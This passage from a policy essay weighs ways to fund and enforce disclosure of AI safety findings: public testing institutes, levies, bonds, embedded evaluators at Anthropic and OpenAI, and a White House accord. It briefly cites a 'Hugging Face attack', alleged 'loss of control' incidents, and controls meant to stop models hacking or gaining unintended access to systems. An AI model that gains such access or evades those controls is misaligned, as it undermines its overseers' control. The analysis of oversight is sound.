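CAISSI has a budget of $15 million a year and UK AISI nearly $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin's commentary in Delo. ABC News gave somewhat lower figures for both. Companies can spend much more. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than 13 times Lee and Hedlin's figure for CAISSI.

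Taxpayers fund these institutes, and anyone can use what they publish. But a larger budget doesn't give the institutes access to unreleased models or their logs. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can withhold these without penalty, and the testers may never know what they missed. Public money is therefore most reliable for work that needs nobody's permission, such as building test software and testing models after release.

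CAISI has no founding statute. An administration can rename it, change its tasks or close it without asking Congress, and one has already renamed it and changed its tasks. No law obliges it to publish its reports. A developer that doubts the centre will exist in three years has less reason to stay on good terms with it. A statute could require publication, though Congress could still cut the budget. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no founding statute either, so an institute can operate without one while it has political support.

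### Levies on developers

A levy would move the cost from taxpayers to the companies whose models create the risk. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to the British level would take about another $75 million a year, or $15 million from each of the five developers that have testing agreements with it. Dividing the sum equally among the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025 would cost about $1.3 million per model. That would be a negligible expense for OpenAI, but perhaps not for a small laboratory. Basing the levy on computing power would put most of the cost on the companies with the largest training runs.

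Other industries already pay for their own oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and drug manufacturers pay fees towards the review of their products. An agency that depends on such fees may become reluctant to upset the companies, so a law should set the amount and direct the money to a fund that the companies don't control.

A levy gives developers no reason to be candid, because they owe the same amount whatever they disclose. The government could refund part of the levy to developers that give testers early access and complete logs. But if an omission had a 10% chance of being detected, the risk of losing a $5 million refund would deter only omissions that save a developer up to $500,000.

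### Benefits for those who take part

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group usually won't pay for something they would get anyway, even if all of them would gain from it. They contribute if the group also offers a benefit it can deny to those who don't, which Olson called a selective incentive. Many American farmers, for example, joined the Farm Bureau partly to get cheap insurance.

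Governments could use their contracts to require AI suppliers to notify anyone whose systems their agents enter. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order had nothing to do with sharing safety findings, but it shows that a government can attach conditions to the AI it buys.

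If hiding an incident saves a supplier $5 million and officials have a 10% chance of finding out, the threat of losing government contracts deters the supplier only if it would lose at least $50 million in profit. The threat is weak against a developer that sells little to the government or whose model the government can't easily replace.

An insurer could refuse to cover developers that hide incidents, and it has a reason to check because it pays for the damage. However, insurers compete on what they know about risks, so they would probably keep the details of claims to themselves. Outsiders would then benefit from any safer behaviour but learn little from the incidents. The largest developers could also do without insurance.

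Making market access conditional on sharing safety information, as the EU's AI Act does, also works on foreign companies that want customers in that market. A developer that gives its model away for free has less to lose from being shut out.

### Making developers pay a bond

Kolt and colleagues propose a bond for voluntary reporting. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages, as long as it took part in good faith. Unlike a fine, the bond would not require anyone to sue for the money, because the developer would already have paid it.

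If the developer loses the whole bond, B, when somebody discovers an omission, disclosure pays when B ≥ d/q. The table gives the smallest bond that works, in millions of dollars:

| Cost of disclosing | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |

The bond can be somewhat smaller if discovery also makes the finding public, because the developer then bears the cost of disclosure anyway. The required bond falls to d(1 − q)/q, which is $45 million instead of $50 million in the middle of the table.

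These sums are manageable for routine findings but not for the worst ones. If admitting an incident would reduce the value of a trillion-dollar company by 0.1%, disclosure would cost it $1 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, the bond would have to be about $10 billion to deter concealment, and no developer would voluntarily post that much.

Returning the money in stages also weakens the incentive. Suppose a developer gets back $10 million a year from a $50 million bond. In the last year only $10 million is at stake, so at the same 10% chance of detection the bond deters only omissions that save up to $1 million. It would be better for the scheme to pay the developer interest and hold the full sum until some time after the developer leaves, because incidents can take months to discover.

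A single bond also fails to deter a developer that hides many findings. Hiding ten findings that would each cost $5 million to disclose saves the developer $50 million. If each has an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the expected loss from a $50 million bond is only about $33 million. Charging a separate amount for each hidden finding would solve this.

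The scheme also needs someone to judge whether participants acted in good faith. Rivals shouldn't receive the forfeited money, because they would then profit from accusing each other. The auditors that Kolt and colleagues suggest for a compulsory system would be just as useful here, since raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary bond by four fifths.

### Waiting for others to join

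No developer wants to be the only one that pays a bond and publishes its failures. An agreement can deal with this by taking effect only when enough parties have joined. The economist Scott Barrett has studied such minimum-participation clauses in environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances before it could take effect.

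A clause like this can prevent free riding in the earlier example, where a published test costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. If the agreement requires all five to sign, each pays 2 and has a net gain of 2. If a developer refuses, there is no test and it gets nothing, so all five should sign.

But if the fifth developer refuses anyway, the other four would still gain by paying 2.5 each, so they have good reason to drop the clause and go ahead. The fifth can predict this. Three developers would also go ahead, but two would give up, as the earlier example showed. The clause can therefore keep three developers in the agreement, but it can keep all five only if they can't renegotiate.

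A minimum participation requirement works better when a partial agreement is worth little, as with the containment of agents, and when it is combined with a selective incentive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed outside, so free riders still faced a penalty after the treaty took effect.

A requirement that everyone sign also gives each developer a veto. Letting the agreement take effect once signatories account for a set share, such as two thirds, of the computing power used for frontier training would prevent one reluctant company from blocking the rest.

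### What became of the evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. He didn't wait for a rival to agree first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access matters because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

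The two companies have carried out their promises to different degrees:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Main arrangements | Six METR employees with company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six Apollo employees for four months; Transluce for six weeks; narrower tasks for METR and Goodfire |
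| Restrictions on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; restrictions on talking to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Apollo's reports can't lose a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

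The details on Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. Its other partnerships are at an early stage, and evaluators in its lowest tier need approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

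OpenAI has not yet kept its promise in full. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably discourage an employee who wants to report a hidden problem. OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

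According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. That right is valuable because readers would at least know that something was missing.

METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of what outsiders can expect. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic regards this work as separate from the pledge, but the access was unusually deep. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier.

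Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public therefore received a conclusion with a warning that they couldn't verify it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern is reasonable, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest.

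An evaluator given access by a developer can still disagree with it publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed approval to publish might have left out the point about the threshold.

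### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access and computing credits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Donors therefore pay much of the cost of checking companies that seek trillion-dollar valuations. This protects METR's independence but makes it hard for METR to expand, because donations don't automatically rise when developers train more models.

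Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the same developer. A consulting firm can hire people faster than a small nonprofit, but it has more to lose from a report that offends its client.

Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for this idea. Some auditors worked as usual for the factories that hired them. Others received random assignments and a fixed fee from a central fund, and faced checks on their work. The second group reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced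 their pollution.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show how much paying auditors from a central fund achieved without the checks. AI also has far fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat had, and assigning them at random is difficult when only a handful of organisations can do the work. But a levy could pay auditors from a common fund even if developers still had some say in choosing them.

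### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
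3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies pay for all of this. The accord has no legal force and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense over time. A company that ignores it risks bad publicity, and perhaps a claim that it misled the public, but the accord itself imposes no penalty. The auditor may well discover what managers would prefer to hide, but it reports to the board, and the accord neither requires the company to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A finding can therefore pass through all four layers without being reported outside the company.

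At the meeting on 3 December, the signatories set dates for external auditors, minimum internal controls and other steps. According to CNA, each company should also form its internal team and announce a process for implementing the controls by the end of the year. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to see which companies are late, but a company can meet all of them while letting its auditor see very little.

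A weak collective promise can also make a stronger individual one easier to forget. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked its agreements with the four evaluators to the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge, and sees this as an apparent retreat from employee-level access.

### Whether to compel disclosure

Requiring companies to share safety information burdens small companies more than large ones. If keeping records and preparing reports costs $2 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a small company can also train a dangerous model.

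A company that reports only because the law requires it tends to write the minimum, which in New York is a short and plain statement. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone warn that mandatory or redundant sharing may reduce the amount and quality of information. They propose that developers voluntarily report test results and computing power to a small government team of one policy manager and two experts. They also worry that developers might avoid tests that could reveal risks. This can happen in a voluntary scheme too, if developers expect officials to use the results against them.

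The argument against relying on volunteers is that they leave or withhold information when sharing would cost them most. Suppose a developer makes 100 findings in a year, and disclosure would cost it $1 million each for 95 of them and $50 million each for the other five. If the expected loss from hiding a finding is $10 million, the developer will share the 95 and hide the five. Anyone who judged the scheme by the number of reports would think it was working very well.

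The negotiations over evaluators showed this pressure. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, but as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI denied that it wanted approval rights over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions.

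OpenAI also dismissed three employees that month. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, remaining employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Mitiga's co-founder had earlier counted roughly 30 cases in disclosures by four companies. The 80 incidents are allegations, and the two counts may cover different kinds of events. If they are roughly comparable, voluntary disclosure revealed fewer than half of OpenAI's incidents.

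Mandatory disclosure can also make admitting a failure less damaging to a developer, because its competitors must admit theirs too. It is best used for facts that an auditor can verify, such as those in the plain notice to victims suggested earlier, while the analysis of causes stays voluntary. A levy on the largest developers could pay the auditors, so that taxpayers and donors would not have to.

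The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who pays | What a developer loses by withholding | Who might notice | What reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing centre | Taxpayers | Nothing | The centre's testers | Whatever the centre publishes |
| Levy | Developers | Nothing, or a refund | Testers or auditors funded by the levy | Whatever they publish |
| Procurement conditions | Suppliers, and perhaps the government through higher prices | Government contracts | Contract auditors, victims | What the contract requires |
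| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | Cover, or a lower premium | The insurer | Safer behaviour, but few details |
| Market access | Developers | Customers in that market | The regulator, victims | What the law makes public |
| Developer bond | Developers | Some or all of the deposit | Auditors | Nothing, unless reports go beyond the members |
| Minimum participation | Signatories | The whole agreement, if the others would really abandon it | Other signatories, with auditors' help | What the agreement makes public |
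| Embedded evaluators | Donors or the developer | Reputation | Evaluators inside the company | Reports with redactions |
| White House accord | Developers | Reputation | An auditor that the company hires | No guaranteed reports |
| Reporting law | Developers and the state | A fine | Victims, employees, officials | Little under current American state laws |
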